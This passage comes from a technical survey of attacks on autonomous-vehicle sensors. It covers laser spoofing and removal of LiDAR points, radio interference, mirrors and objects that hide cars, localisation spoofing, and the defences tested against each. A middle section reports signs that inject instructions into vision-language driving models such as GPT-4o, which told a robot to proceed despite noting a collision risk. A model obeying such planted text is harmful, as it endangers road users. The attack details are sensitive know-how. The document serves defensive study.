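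But the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which they could draw a shape with false points. Five of the six newer models randomise the time between pulses, a feature that manufacturers added to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to guess when the LiDAR will fire. A guess that is wrong by Δt moves the point by cΔt/2, so an error of 20 nanoseconds moves it by 3 metres. The largest error for each of the five sensors ranged from about 5 metres to 191 metres, so a car-shaped pattern smears along the sensor's lines of sight.

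Whether a detector still mistakes the smear for a car depends on its design and training data. Sato and colleagues simulated the effect on five detector designs trained on the same driving dataset. Without randomisation, the phantom car fooled them 80% to 100% of the time. With it, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. They also compared versions of one design, PointPillars, trained on different data. Randomisation cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 10% against the version from Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Against the version trained on the nuScenes dataset, the rate stayed at 100% for every sensor's level of randomisation.

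The nuScenes version of the detector can recognise a car from as few as ten scattered points. This helps when a lorry blocks most of a real car from view, and it made the detector harder to fool with removal attacks. However, it also lets an attacker create a phantom car with only a few scattered false points. The Apollo version was harder to fool with phantoms but more vulnerable to removal attacks. A carmaker that tunes its detector to ignore phantoms may therefore make real cars easier to hide.

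Timing randomisation still works against precise injection. The same group returned to injection in 2025 but used an older sensor with predictable pulse timing, because it still could not draw false objects on a sensor with randomised timing.

### Removal doesn't need a prediction

Hiding a real object takes much less precision than creating a fake one. Sato and colleagues designed a removal attack that isn't synchronized with the LiDAR and instead sends pulses so often that some arrive whenever the receiver is detecting echoes. When a false pulse replaces the real echo, the point moves to a random distance or drops out of the data. The attacker can't choose where the points go, but moving or removing them is enough to erase the object's shape.

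The team measured this attack on seven of the nine sensors.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | Points removed within the attacked angles |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | predictable timing | 78% |
| VLP-32c | predictable timing | 72% |
| Horizon | timing randomisation | 80% |
| RealSense L515 | timing randomisation | 91% |
| Helios | timing randomisation | 25% |
| OS1-32 | timing randomisation, rare wavelength | 44%, across less than 1° |
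| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 2% |

The attack beam covered only the middle of Helios's unusually tall field of view, but other vehicles appear in that part, and the removal rate there was similar to that of the other sensors. The L515 reaches only nine metres, so its 91% is weak evidence about cars. The OS1-32 lost just 28 points because the team couldn't buy a strong enough laser at its wavelength. That protects it for now, but the protection would weaken if more manufacturers chose that wavelength and suitable lasers became common.

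Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The team also simulated an Apollo-controlled car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary saloon. With the Helios sensor, the car crashed in all ten runs when the attack began 17 metres or more from the saloon. The VLP-16 results were almost the same. Timing randomisation had lowered the attack's success against detectors by 35% on average, but it didn't prevent crashes in these runs.

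There were no crashes with the XT32. It fires two pulses for each measurement, appears to vary the gap between them, and accepts a pair of echoes only if their gap matches. Sato and colleagues inferred this from the pulses because Hesai, the manufacturer, publishes no description. Under attack, the detector still missed the obstacle up to 32% of the time, but the tracker probably prevented crashes by retaining the obstacle's position in those frames.

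Fingerprinting was much less useful against injection attacks than against removal attacks. About 100 false points still got through by chance, and a permissive detector needs far fewer than that to report a car. In simulation, this level of fingerprinting reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3% on average, compared with 63% for removal attacks.

Sato and colleagues reported their findings to seven LiDAR suppliers and three autonomous vehicle companies. Five of the ten were investigating when the team presented the work. A reader in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that a sensor with both protections would be fairly safe.

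### Why a secret gap was not enough

The accidental matches on the XT32 turned out to be important. Suppose the receiver accepts a pair of pulses when the gap between them is within τ of the correct value on either side, so the accepted window is 2τ wide. Any false pulse can pass as the first of a pair. The attacker then needs another false pulse to land in the window. If false pulses arrive at random at an average rate f, the window contains 2τf of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

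1 − exp(−2τf)

In a hypothetical case where 2τf is 0.02, the chance of an accidental match is 2%. If the attacker sends pulses 25 times as often, 2τf becomes 0.5 and the chance rises to 39%. Choosing a new random gap for every measurement doesn't help, because the attacker fills the time with pulses instead of guessing the gap.

Evenly spaced pulses are even more likely to match. The chance that one lands inside the window is the window's width divided by the spacing between pulses, and once the spacing is smaller than the window, at least one always does.

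Manufacturers could narrow the range of gaps between pulses that the receiver accepts, but noise and sloping surfaces mean that a real echo never returns with exactly the gap the sensor sent. A very strict receiver would therefore reject real echoes.

In 2024, heat in the attacker's laser protected the XT32. A laser that fires faster gets hotter and its pulses weaken, and a false pulse weaker than the real echo has no effect. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, got round this by firing rapidly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The laser could cool during the rest of each sweep, which allowed more than 25 times the earlier pulse rate. The attacker needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing, but not its exact schedule or the secret gap.

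When nothing was moving, the adaptive attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points of another fingerprinted sensor, Hesai's AT128, within an area 20° wide and 16° high. The older attack removed at most about 20% from either. The older attack was enough against a third fingerprinted LiDAR, the Livox Mid-360, perhaps because its receiver tolerates larger errors in the gap. Outdoors, the adaptive attack hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

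An area of that size covers at least 95% of the objects more than six metres away in a standard driving dataset, so it is enough to hide almost any single object. Within it, the fingerprint's durability was zero. Over wider areas the XT32 kept more of its protection, because the attack laser had less time to cool. When the team spread the attack over 60°, it removed 38% of the points. With the VLP-16's 78% as a rough baseline for no defence, that leaves about half of the protection measured in 2024:

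durability ≈ (78 − 38) ÷ (78 − 2) = 53%

On the AT128 the attack still removed 90% of the points at 60°, so the XT32's result doesn't extend to fingerprinting in general.

### What happened with moving cars

A laser that works in a laboratory might miss a small sensor on the roof of a fast car. Sato and colleagues built a system that found and followed the sensor from up to 110 metres away. They put the system beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing nearby, and a human drove a car with a LiDAR towards them. The team recorded whether a detector found the pedestrian in the LiDAR's data.

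They used the older removal attack on the Horizon, which randomises its timing, and the adaptive attack on the fingerprinted AT128. The table shows the results at 60 km/h. The no-attack columns give the share of cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. The team did not break those runs down by speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed with no attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed with no attack |
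|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon results, the detector nearly always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres without an attack, but under attack it nearly always failed until the car was 20 metres away. The attack worked about as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h. At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at that distance will probably hit them.

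The AT128 results are much harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the attack hid a pedestrian whom the detector otherwise always found. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at shorter distances to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so didn't fire. But the detector performed poorly at these distances even without an attack. If attack success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres is no higher than the miss rate without an attack, and at less than 10 metres the pedestrian was easier to detect under attack. There were only four runs at each speed, so some of this may be noise.

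So we can't tell from these numbers whether a car with an AT128 would have stopped. At 60 km/h, a car covers ten metres in about 0.6 seconds. If the LiDAR produces ten frames a second, the planner would get about one detection between 40 and 30 metres, and three more before the braking point. That might be enough for a cautious system to stop. A better detector would help the defender, but Sato and colleagues think they could fix the missed triggers by predicting the LiDAR's sweep from earlier frames.

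Injecting false points worked only on the older VLP-32c. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the team placed a phantom wall ahead of it, with about 250 points at 50 to 60 metres and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres. A phantom needs to last only a few frames to cause hard braking, so even an intermittent attack can be dangerous.

The team also attacked a small vehicle while it drove itself using the open-source software Autoware.ai. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car at 5 km/h under the removal attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. These are the strongest whole-vehicle results, but the sensor was again the VLP-32c, which has neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting. Nobody has yet published a test of an attack on a protected LiDAR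 in a vehicle driving itself at road speed.

The road was straight and flat, and the attacker knew the height of the sensor, so the device only had to turn from side to side. Hills and bends would make the attack harder, though most fast roads have long stretches without either. The device also followed only one LiDAR. A second one covering the same area might help protect the car, but Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with each other where they overlap, so a single sensor probably covers most directions. Sato and colleagues couldn't test the sensors that companies such as Waymo build for themselves.

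### Why manufacturers can't just add more pulses

A fingerprint of eight pulses would be much harder to match by accident than one of two. But eye-safety rules limit how much laser light a sensor can send out, so if it uses N pulses for each measurement, each pulse can have only 1/N of the power. The returning light falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks to about 1/√N of the single-pulse range. A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two, 100 with four and 71 with eight. Longer patterns also take more time.

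In 2024, Sato and colleagues suggested using a code that is harder to match but needs no more pulses, or a wavelength that eyes tolerate better, such as 1,550 nanometres, which would allow more power. They had no such sensor to test.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, tried the better code. Their prototype chip still sends two pulses, but randomises their relative strength as well as the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if

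|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where the ratio is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second, and ε is the error the receiver tolerates. A distant or dark object weakens both pulses, but it weakens them equally, because they follow the same path less than a microsecond apart. The ratio therefore survives the journey, as long as the receiver isn't saturated with light.

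Suppose one false pulse in ten in the invented example above happens to have the right strength. If strength is independent of timing, the chance of a match at the higher pulse rate falls from 39% to 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 5%. An attacker who knows exactly how the system works may still not know which ratio the sensor will use next.

The team attacked the prototype while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. It lost every measurement without the strength check but kept 73% with it. That may well be enough to keep the pedestrian visible, because in the moving tests with the Horizon, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

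But the team ran the check afterwards on recorded signals, not on the chip during the attack. They had recorded the signals by scanning the scene twice, with the laser at a different strength each time. The team has yet to show that the chip can send a random pair and authenticate it within a single measurement. The experiment was indoors and used only the older attack, which had already failed against the XT32's simpler fingerprint. The obvious next test is the adaptive attack of 2025, since the chip was a response to it.

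Besides rejecting false pulses, the receiver has to find its own pair among all the others, which gets harder as the pulses become denser. Varying the strength can also shorten the sensor's range, because the sensor has to detect both pulses to check their ratio. The driver circuit can turn a pulse down to a tenth of full power, and by the same square-root rule, the sensor would detect such a pulse at only about a third of its normal range. A designer could avoid the weakest pulses, but that would leave fewer possible ratios, making the right one easier for an attacker to match.

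A relay passes both checks because it sends back the LiDAR's own pulses, with the right gap and ratio. Nonaka and colleagues say this needs a separate defence. The 2015 relay attack thus remains a problem for a 2026 chip, although it can only make points appear further away than the attacker. That is less of a limitation against flash LiDARs, which light up a wide area at once. In the 2024 tests, a relay moved an entire row of one flash sensor's measurements far into the distance, which hid whatever was in that row. Fingerprinting the light also doesn't protect against radio interference, which *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used to hide a car from a moving LiDAR.

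### Recovering the scene after an attack

Other defences try to detect false pulses after they get in. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attack in the raw timing data, where rapid pulses leave a recognisable pattern of frequencies. This kind of detector can warn the car, but it can't recover the echoes that the attack replaced, so the car has to rely on its other sensors to slow down or stop. False alarms are also a problem, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very accurate detector.

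The real echoes are often still in the sensor's signal. For each measurement, a LiDAR records how the light rises and falls over time, picks out a peak and usually discards the rest. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, keep the whole recording, or waveform, and search it for the weaker real echo.

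PULSAR-Net is a neural network trained to label each part of a LiDAR's waveform as background, real echo or attack. It depends on LiDARs that take several measurements at the same moment. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver gets the same false pulses at the same time. Real echoes differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. In tests on simulated attacks, averaging the waveforms and subtracting the result recovered less than half of the points. PULSAR-Net recovered 86% to 90% with at least five simultaneous measurements.

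When only one laser fires at a time, the network has nothing to compare. It still recovered 68% of the points on simulated nuScenes data, but object detection stayed close to zero. The defence therefore needs a sensor that fires several lasers at once, as well as access to data that most LiDARs discard.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested their network on a real LiDAR that they developed with a major supplier, which takes 96 measurements at once. Although the network had trained only on simulated attacks, it recovered 92% of the vehicles erased by a real attack when the sensor was stationary, and 73% when the sensor was on a car moving at up to about 30 km/h. This is better evidence than exists for the chip, because the method worked on signals from a real moving sensor.

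Yoshida and colleagues again used the older attack in their real test. The adaptive attack of 2025 sends pulses faster in the direction of the hidden object than their simulated training attack does, leaving less space between pulses for a real echo. They argue that the simulated attack is stronger than any known attack, but it sends more pulses only over a full sweep. The network could also create objects that don't exist, and the team did not analyse how often this happens while driving. The network runs at about 32 frames a second, fast enough for a car, but on a high-end desktop graphics card.

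An attacker who knew about this defence would try to send different pulses to different receivers. Yoshida and colleagues consider this impractical because it would take several beams no more than a millimetre wide, all aimed at a moving sensor up to 100 metres away. They are probably right about a roadside attacker. Nobody has tested how the network performs against a device much closer to the sensor, such as one on a vehicle in the next lane.

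They suggest running the network only when a detector raises an alarm, and report that the detector from Suzuki and colleagues catches at least 90% of attacks at cruising speed. An attack that avoids the detector would therefore also avoid the reconstruction. Running the network all the time would fix this, but it would use more power and expose the car to any false objects the network produces during normal driving.

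### Changing how the sensor measures distance

Frequency-modulated LiDAR does without pulses. It sends a continuous beam whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the returning light with a copy of the light it is sending out. By the time an echo arrives, the outgoing beam has moved to a higher frequency. If the frequency rises at a rate S and the difference between the two beams is F, the distance is

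d = cF/(2S)

Ordinary light from other sources has no fixed relationship with the outgoing beam, so it doesn't produce a steady difference and the receiver mostly filters it out. A flood of pulses should therefore disrupt these sensors much less than it disrupts a conventional LiDAR. Nonaka and colleagues agree, but say that complexity and cost still keep the sensors out of many cars.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, also use a physical property of light. They check a signal's Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by movement, to tell whether it came from the LiDAR itself. They evaluated the idea numerically and have not shown it working on a road.

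Frequency-modulated LiDAR looks like the most promising long-term option, because rejecting light from other sources is part of how it measures distance. But none of the attack studies above included a LiDAR of this type. In 2020, someone could have made a similar argument for timing randomisation, which does stop the attacks known at the time. An attacker who copied the beam's changing frequency, or relayed the beam itself, would be a much harder test than a flood of pulses.

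## When one channel is closed, where does the attack go?

If a better pulse fingerprint makes lasers a poor way to hide a car from a LiDAR, an attacker can instead disturb the sensor with radio waves or prop cardboard beside the car. How much the fingerprint helps therefore depends on how well those other methods work and what they cost.

### How much risk is left

Give each channel j a success rate s_j for the attacker's goal, and a cost c_j that covers money, skill and the danger of getting caught. An attacker with budget B can use any channel that costs B or less, and will sensibly choose the best one. The risk left is

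R(B) = the largest s_j among the channels with c_j ≤ B

In an invented case, a laser succeeds 0.9 of the time, a physical object 0.6 and radio interference 0.4. A new defence cuts the laser's success to 0.2, and its designers report a drop of 0.7. But the attacker switches to objects and succeeds 0.6 of the time, so the risk has fallen by only 0.3. The share of the measured protection lost to displacement is

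1 − 0.3/0.7 = 57%

More work on lasers would gain nothing against this attacker, since even a perfect laser defence leaves the risk at 0.6.

Suppose we rate the difficulty of the laser attack at 3, the radio attack at 5 and the object at 8. The object is the hardest because someone has to place it in the street, where people might notice.

| Attacker's budget (invented) | Risk before | Risk after | Lost to displacement |
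|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 (object) | 57% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 (radio) | 29% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 (laser) | 0% |

The same defence is worth more than twice as much against the poorest attacker as against the richest. So a defence that only moves the attack to another channel can still be worth buying if attacks through that channel are more expensive, require the attacker to come closer or are easier to notice.

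The formula assumes that the attacker knows the success rates and uses one channel at a time. An attacker who tried both the object and radio would succeed with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, if the two fail independently. A defence can also affect several channels at once. Timing randomisation, for example, should hinder any attack whose signal, light or radio, has to arrive at a particular moment.

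### Radio interference reaches the circuits directly

A pulse fingerprint helps the receiver identify genuine light pulses, but radio interference enters through the wires and circuit traces inside the sensor, which act as accidental antennas. If the interference hides a real echo in noise, checking the fingerprint can't recover the echo.

*PhantomLiDAR* also exploits parts of the sensor that don't process echoes. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature and power supply, and may discard its measurements when something looks wrong. Interference can make a healthy sensor appear faulty, so that its safety software discards good measurements. Interfering with the part that tracks the spinning or tilting optics can shut the LiDAR down until someone restarts it.

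The attack removed points from all five LiDARs tested. Three had both randomised timing and coded pulses, the combination that looked safest in early 2024. Those three lost only some of their points with the antenna 30 centimetres away, while the other two lost all of theirs. The coding may not explain the difference, since the paper speculates that the radio waves reached only some of the circuits.

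*PhantomLiDAR* reports drawing a pedestrian on the RS-16, a LiDAR that it lists as having randomised timing. This is hard to reconcile with the laser experiments, in which randomised timing stopped attackers from drawing shapes. The attack device detected the LiDAR's own laser and timed its signal from that. The attack might work if the sensor varies the gap between firing cycles and keeps the order within each cycle fixed, but the paper doesn't explain it.

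The main drawback of this channel is its short range. Outdoors, the attack hid a car from a VLP-16 at up to 5.5 metres, whereas the best laser system followed its target from 110 metres. But aiming is much easier than with a laser, since the antenna could point 35° to one side and still hide the car from a metre away. The attack can also be cheap, as a version costing less than $200 could remove points and shut down the VLP-16.

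The attack hid the attacker's own car in 87% of frames when both cars were moving at under 10 km/h, and in 84% when the victim turned past the attacker's parked car within four metres. Hiding one's own car at such close range might be useful for insurance fraud, but it would be an unlikely way to harm a stranger. These tests also used the VLP-16, which has neither randomised timing nor a fingerprint. For the three LiDARs with both protections, the paper reports partial removal from 30 centimetres and a complete shutdown of one, the RS-M1, from 50 centimetres. The team did not try the attack on a commercial autonomous vehicle.

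The paper suggests metal shielding, filters, and circuits that subtract interference common to two wires as defences. It didn't test them, but some of its observations hint that ordinary engineering helps. One LiDAR showed none of the distance errors that interference caused in the others, which the paper attributes to better protection of its received signals. Only the VLP-16 and the RS-M1 shut down, and the paper suggests that newer models handle serious faults better.

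An attacker with far more resources could corrupt the sensor's own software. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware inside a LiDAR that waits for a coded signal. On a military vehicle running its normal driving software, a signal from about 30 metres away could stop the vehicle, make it swerve around phantom obstacles, or make it crash by hiding a real one. Checking the incoming light can't help if the malware alters the LiDAR points afterwards. But the attacker first has to get malware into the sensor, so closing the laser channel would still deter most attackers.

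### Objects and mirrors return genuine echoes

A piece of cardboard passes any check that a pulse came from the LiDAR itself, because it reflects the LiDAR's own light. Researchers have hidden parked cars from detectors by putting a specially shaped object on the roof, or ordinary objects at carefully chosen places nearby. The extra points from these objects change the pattern the detector has learned to recognise as a car, even though most of the car's own points are still there.

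Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, start from the observation that the extra objects can be almost anything, but the thing they hide is nearly always an ordinary car. Their defence therefore learns what cars look like:

1. It removes the road surface from the point cloud and groups the remaining points ahead into clusters. If the most car-like cluster is somewhere the detector reports no car, the defence treats it as suspicious.
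2. A neural network estimates the surface of the car that might be inside the cluster. It draws a rough surface of 128 points when the cluster is sparse and a finer one of 512 when it is dense.
3. The defence measures how far each point in the cluster is from that surface, deletes the points that are too far away, and gives the cleaned cloud back to the detector.

The third step uses a simple rule. For a measured point p and estimated surface points q, the defence deletes p if

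min over q of ‖p − q‖² > T

The defence deletes parts of the real car if T is too small and leaves in the attacker's objects if T is too large. Training therefore alternates between improving the surface network and adjusting T.

Without the defence, the detector found 11% to 26% of the attacked cars, depending on which of four attacks the team used. In frames where an attack had succeeded, the defence recovered the car 88% to 95% of the time, at distances from 10 to 50 metres. An earlier defence from the same group did somewhat worse and took two to three seconds per frame, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel more than 20 metres. The new one took under 0.06 seconds per frame on a workstation.

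It also coped well with attacks missing from its training. Against one attack that places ordinary objects around the car, the recovery rate fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. Since every chosen frame was a successful attack, the success rate with no defence is 100%, and

durability = (100 − 11.7) ÷ (100 − 6.7) = 95%

Even a version trained on random clumps of points instead of real attacks recovered 72% to 90% of the cars. In road tests with a real LiDAR, the defence recovered a parked saloon in 87% to 93% of attacked frames. It recovered a van in only 80%, although the team had added vans to the training data.

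False alarms were rare in simulation. The defended system's most common one was mistaking a bus shelter for a car, which happened in 2.1% of frames. On a small vehicle computer, the defence and detector together took 0.09 or 0.12 seconds per frame, depending on the detector. That is close to the limit of 0.1 seconds per frame for a LiDAR that produces ten frames a second.

The 95% figure measures durability against new attacks that ignore the defence. Zhang and colleagues report no attack designed with knowledge of it, and such an attack would have obvious targets. The network runs only when it receives a car-like cluster that the detector has missed, and it assumes that the attacker's objects stand clear of the car's surface. Encouragingly, the defence still recovered 87% of the cars when the team put objects between the two vehicles, where they block part of the view.

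The defence also works only if it receives the car's points. If a laser or radio attack erases them, the defence has no cluster to examine, so a carmaker would need to protect the sensor as well.

Mirrors create a related problem. Suppose a roadside mirror is 10 metres from the LiDAR and reflects a car another 5 metres away. The pulses travel 15 metres each way, so the LiDAR reports a car 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be empty road. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors both to hide real objects and to add false ones. The mirror attack is much like the relay attack on the fingerprinting chip, but needs no electronics. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that the materials cost tens of dollars, and proposes a way to find the phantom points without knowing where the mirror is.

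### Misleading the car about where it is

An attacker can also keep the laser and change the goal. A self-driving car often works out its position by scan matching. It slides and rotates the latest point cloud until it lines up with the previous one or with a stored map. If e(Tp) is the distance between a point p, after a movement T, and its nearest match, the software looks for the T that minimises

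the sum over all points p of e(Tp)²

The best T gives how far the car has moved. False points can skew this estimate without hiding a road user or creating a fake one, so a defence built into the object detector would miss the attack.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested this outdoors on a small ground vehicle, from up to 50 metres away. Removing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in the vehicle's estimated position, depending on which of three algorithms it used. Injecting points caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. An error of 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, can be enough for a car to touch the lane line.

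Injection had worked better in simulation, but the real device could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. The attack's success also depended on the surroundings. On a street with buildings on every side, the points outside the laser's reach were usually enough to keep the estimate accurate. In the open, most of the useful landmarks could lie in one direction, where the attacker could tamper with nearly all of them.

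Nagata and colleagues suggested combining LiDAR with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. The same group later got around this defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), using false walls that move slightly between frames so that the software keeps accepting them as real. They simulated attacks on recorded drives against three systems, two of which already used inertial data. A fixed false wall caused an error of at least three metres 22.8% of the time, and a moving one 87.2% of the time.

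In a real indoor test, the success rate was close to 100% for all three algorithms. That figure comes from running each one 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings, so it reflects how the algorithms perform more than how reliably someone could repeat the attack.

Their defence, ISD-SLAM, uses inertial data differently. The systems that failed blend LiDAR and inertial data into one estimate, so false points can drag it away. ISD-SLAM keeps a separate estimate from inertial sensors or wheel rotation and compares the two. It calculates

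D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ come from earlier simulations. When D passes a threshold, the vehicle discards the LiDAR position and relies on its motion sensors. After the attack it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, the defence caught 97% of the errors caused by attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It has not been tested against a real laser. Nagata and colleagues say that the weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown, which is a serious limitation for a car that can go anywhere. Motion sensors also drift, so the vehicle can't rely on them for long.

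A gentler attack might avoid the alarm. An error that grows by 5 centimetres a second reaches 0.29 metres in about six seconds. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second, that growth is a speed difference of 0.5%, and ordinary wheel slip might also trigger an alarm sensitive enough to detect it. Nobody has shown that an outsider can control the error this precisely, and the tested attack makes the error grow as fast as it can.

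The attacker still has to make the sensor accept false points. Nagata and colleagues say that randomised timing is an effective defence against injection, and that their attack may be limited against LiDARs that use it or pulse signatures. But removing points needs no precise timing, and it caused the larger errors outdoors. The real tests in both papers used older Velodyne models. Testing removal against a car's localisation with a protected LiDAR would show how much of the problem newer sensors solve.

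Sensor protection and ISD-SLAM complement each other. A LiDAR that rejects false light closes one channel, whatever the attacker's goal. ISD-SLAM, which compares the car's position with its motion, protects only one function, but it should work whether a laser, a mirror or radio interference caused the error.

### Cars that can read

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. DriveLM, a research system, prompts such a model with a series of questions about the camera image before choosing an action. This could help in situations its designers didn't foresee, such as a handwritten sign at roadworks. But the model may also follow instructions that an attacker prints on a sign. An ordinary sign detector can't do this because it only chooses from a fixed list of labels.

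In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would make these models choose the wrong action. They tested the signs on new images in DriveLM and on photos taken by a small robot facing an obstacle. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Test (model level) | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
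| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |

InternVL made many of the same mistakes without any attack, so the sign added only 18 points in DriveLM. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. In one case, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the robot to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so bystanders might not understand them.

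GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may not apply to a model that a carmaker would choose today. But the weakness is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

Blocking all text would close the channel, but it would also stop the car from following a road worker's sign. Accepting only authenticated signs has the same problem, because a public road is full of people the car has no record of. A good defence therefore has to stop attacks and still let legitimate instructions through, but most studies test only one of these.

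Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested models with both misleading text and helpful warnings, mostly on image editing and household tasks. In one comparison, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, which would earn full marks in an ordinary attack test. But it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful warnings, so it avoided being misled by ignoring nearly all signs.

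In this defence, one model writes down any instructions it sees in the scene, a second decides whether they are a genuine safety cue or a distraction from the user's request, and a third plans the action. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text. Across seven models, misleading text succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, and six followed at least 90% of the helpful text.

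The second model is essential, because when Chang and colleagues used only the first, Gemini's rate of following misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36%, perhaps because writing the text out drew attention to it. But the judging model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker who knew about it would try to make the sign look like a real safety notice. A believable fake road sign would be hard for any judge to reject and would also fool many human drivers.

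*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text that seems to influence the answer with irrelevant words, then checks whether the answer stays the same. It reports a recovery rate of 68% to 75% on general image questions and a harm rate of about 1% or less. On a road, though, the text that influences the answer includes real signs, so the method would need a way to leave them unchanged.

Attackers can also change their goal from causing wrong decisions to causing late ones. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the scene to make a robot's model reason for too long. A late decision to brake can be as bad as a wrong one, and a filter for false commands could miss the text because it contains no command.

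This channel opened when cars gained the ability to read, and it became attractive to attackers without anyone closing another. In the formula above, adding a channel can raise the remaining risk but never lower it.

### Has anyone measured attackers switching?

Most of this evidence shows that several attacks coexist. Researchers were hiding cars with shaped objects years before anyone broke a pulse fingerprint, so those objects can't have been a response to it. Publication order is also a poor guide to what criminals would do, because researchers get credit for attacking a new channel even when an old one is easier to attack.

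There is better evidence of attackers changing method within a channel. Randomised timing stopped the Keio group from drawing false objects with a laser, but flooding the sensor with pulses still hid real ones. *SoundFence* (2021) tested randomised timing on a car's ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound. It found that an attacker who could no longer predict the timing could raise the success rate by sending sound pulses much more often.

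No study seems to have given attackers a choice of channels and recorded what they did after a defence closed one, although a small study could easily have escaped notice. Published success rates don't show which channel attackers would turn to, because they measure different things. The 96% for lasers is a share of points removed from a stationary LiDAR, the 87% for radio is a share of frames at under 10 km/h, and the 88% for text is a share of answers about photos from a small robot. The highest rate therefore doesn't show which attack is most likely to crash a car.

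A proper study would fix one goal, such as making a car hit an inflatable obstacle on a test track, and measure success by what the car does. Several teams would get the same budget and time, with a penalty if an observer notices them. Half the teams, chosen at random, would attack a car with the new defence and the rest a car without it, using any channel they liked. The researchers would record each team's choice of channel, cost and success. In some additional runs, teams could use only lasers. Comparing the laser-only and free-choice results on the defended car would show how much of the protection attackers undid by switching channels.

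Skilled teams and test tracks are expensive, so the first version could be much smaller. Researchers could try to hide the same parked car from the same fingerprinted LiDAR using a laser, an antenna and some cardboard separately, then compare the three success rates.

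## Does combining sensors make a vehicle harder to fool?

The usual argument for fusing sensors is that if a laser, an antenna or a piece of cardboard hides a parked car from a vehicle's LiDAR, the vehicle's camera can still photograph it. Researchers who fool one sensor often recommend fusion, but Khan and colleagues found that these recommendations were often made without testing whether fusion would stop the attack. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attacked a fused system.

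### What each design assumes

Cameras record colour and texture, but a single camera can't measure distance. LiDAR measures distance but doesn't record colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in fog and rain, though its picture is much coarser. According to *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), the core assumption of sensor fusion is that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information.

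What false data can do depends on where the system combines the sensors:

- Early fusion combines raw data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. It assumes that both sensors' data are genuine and line up in space and time, because false data mix with the rest before any detector runs.
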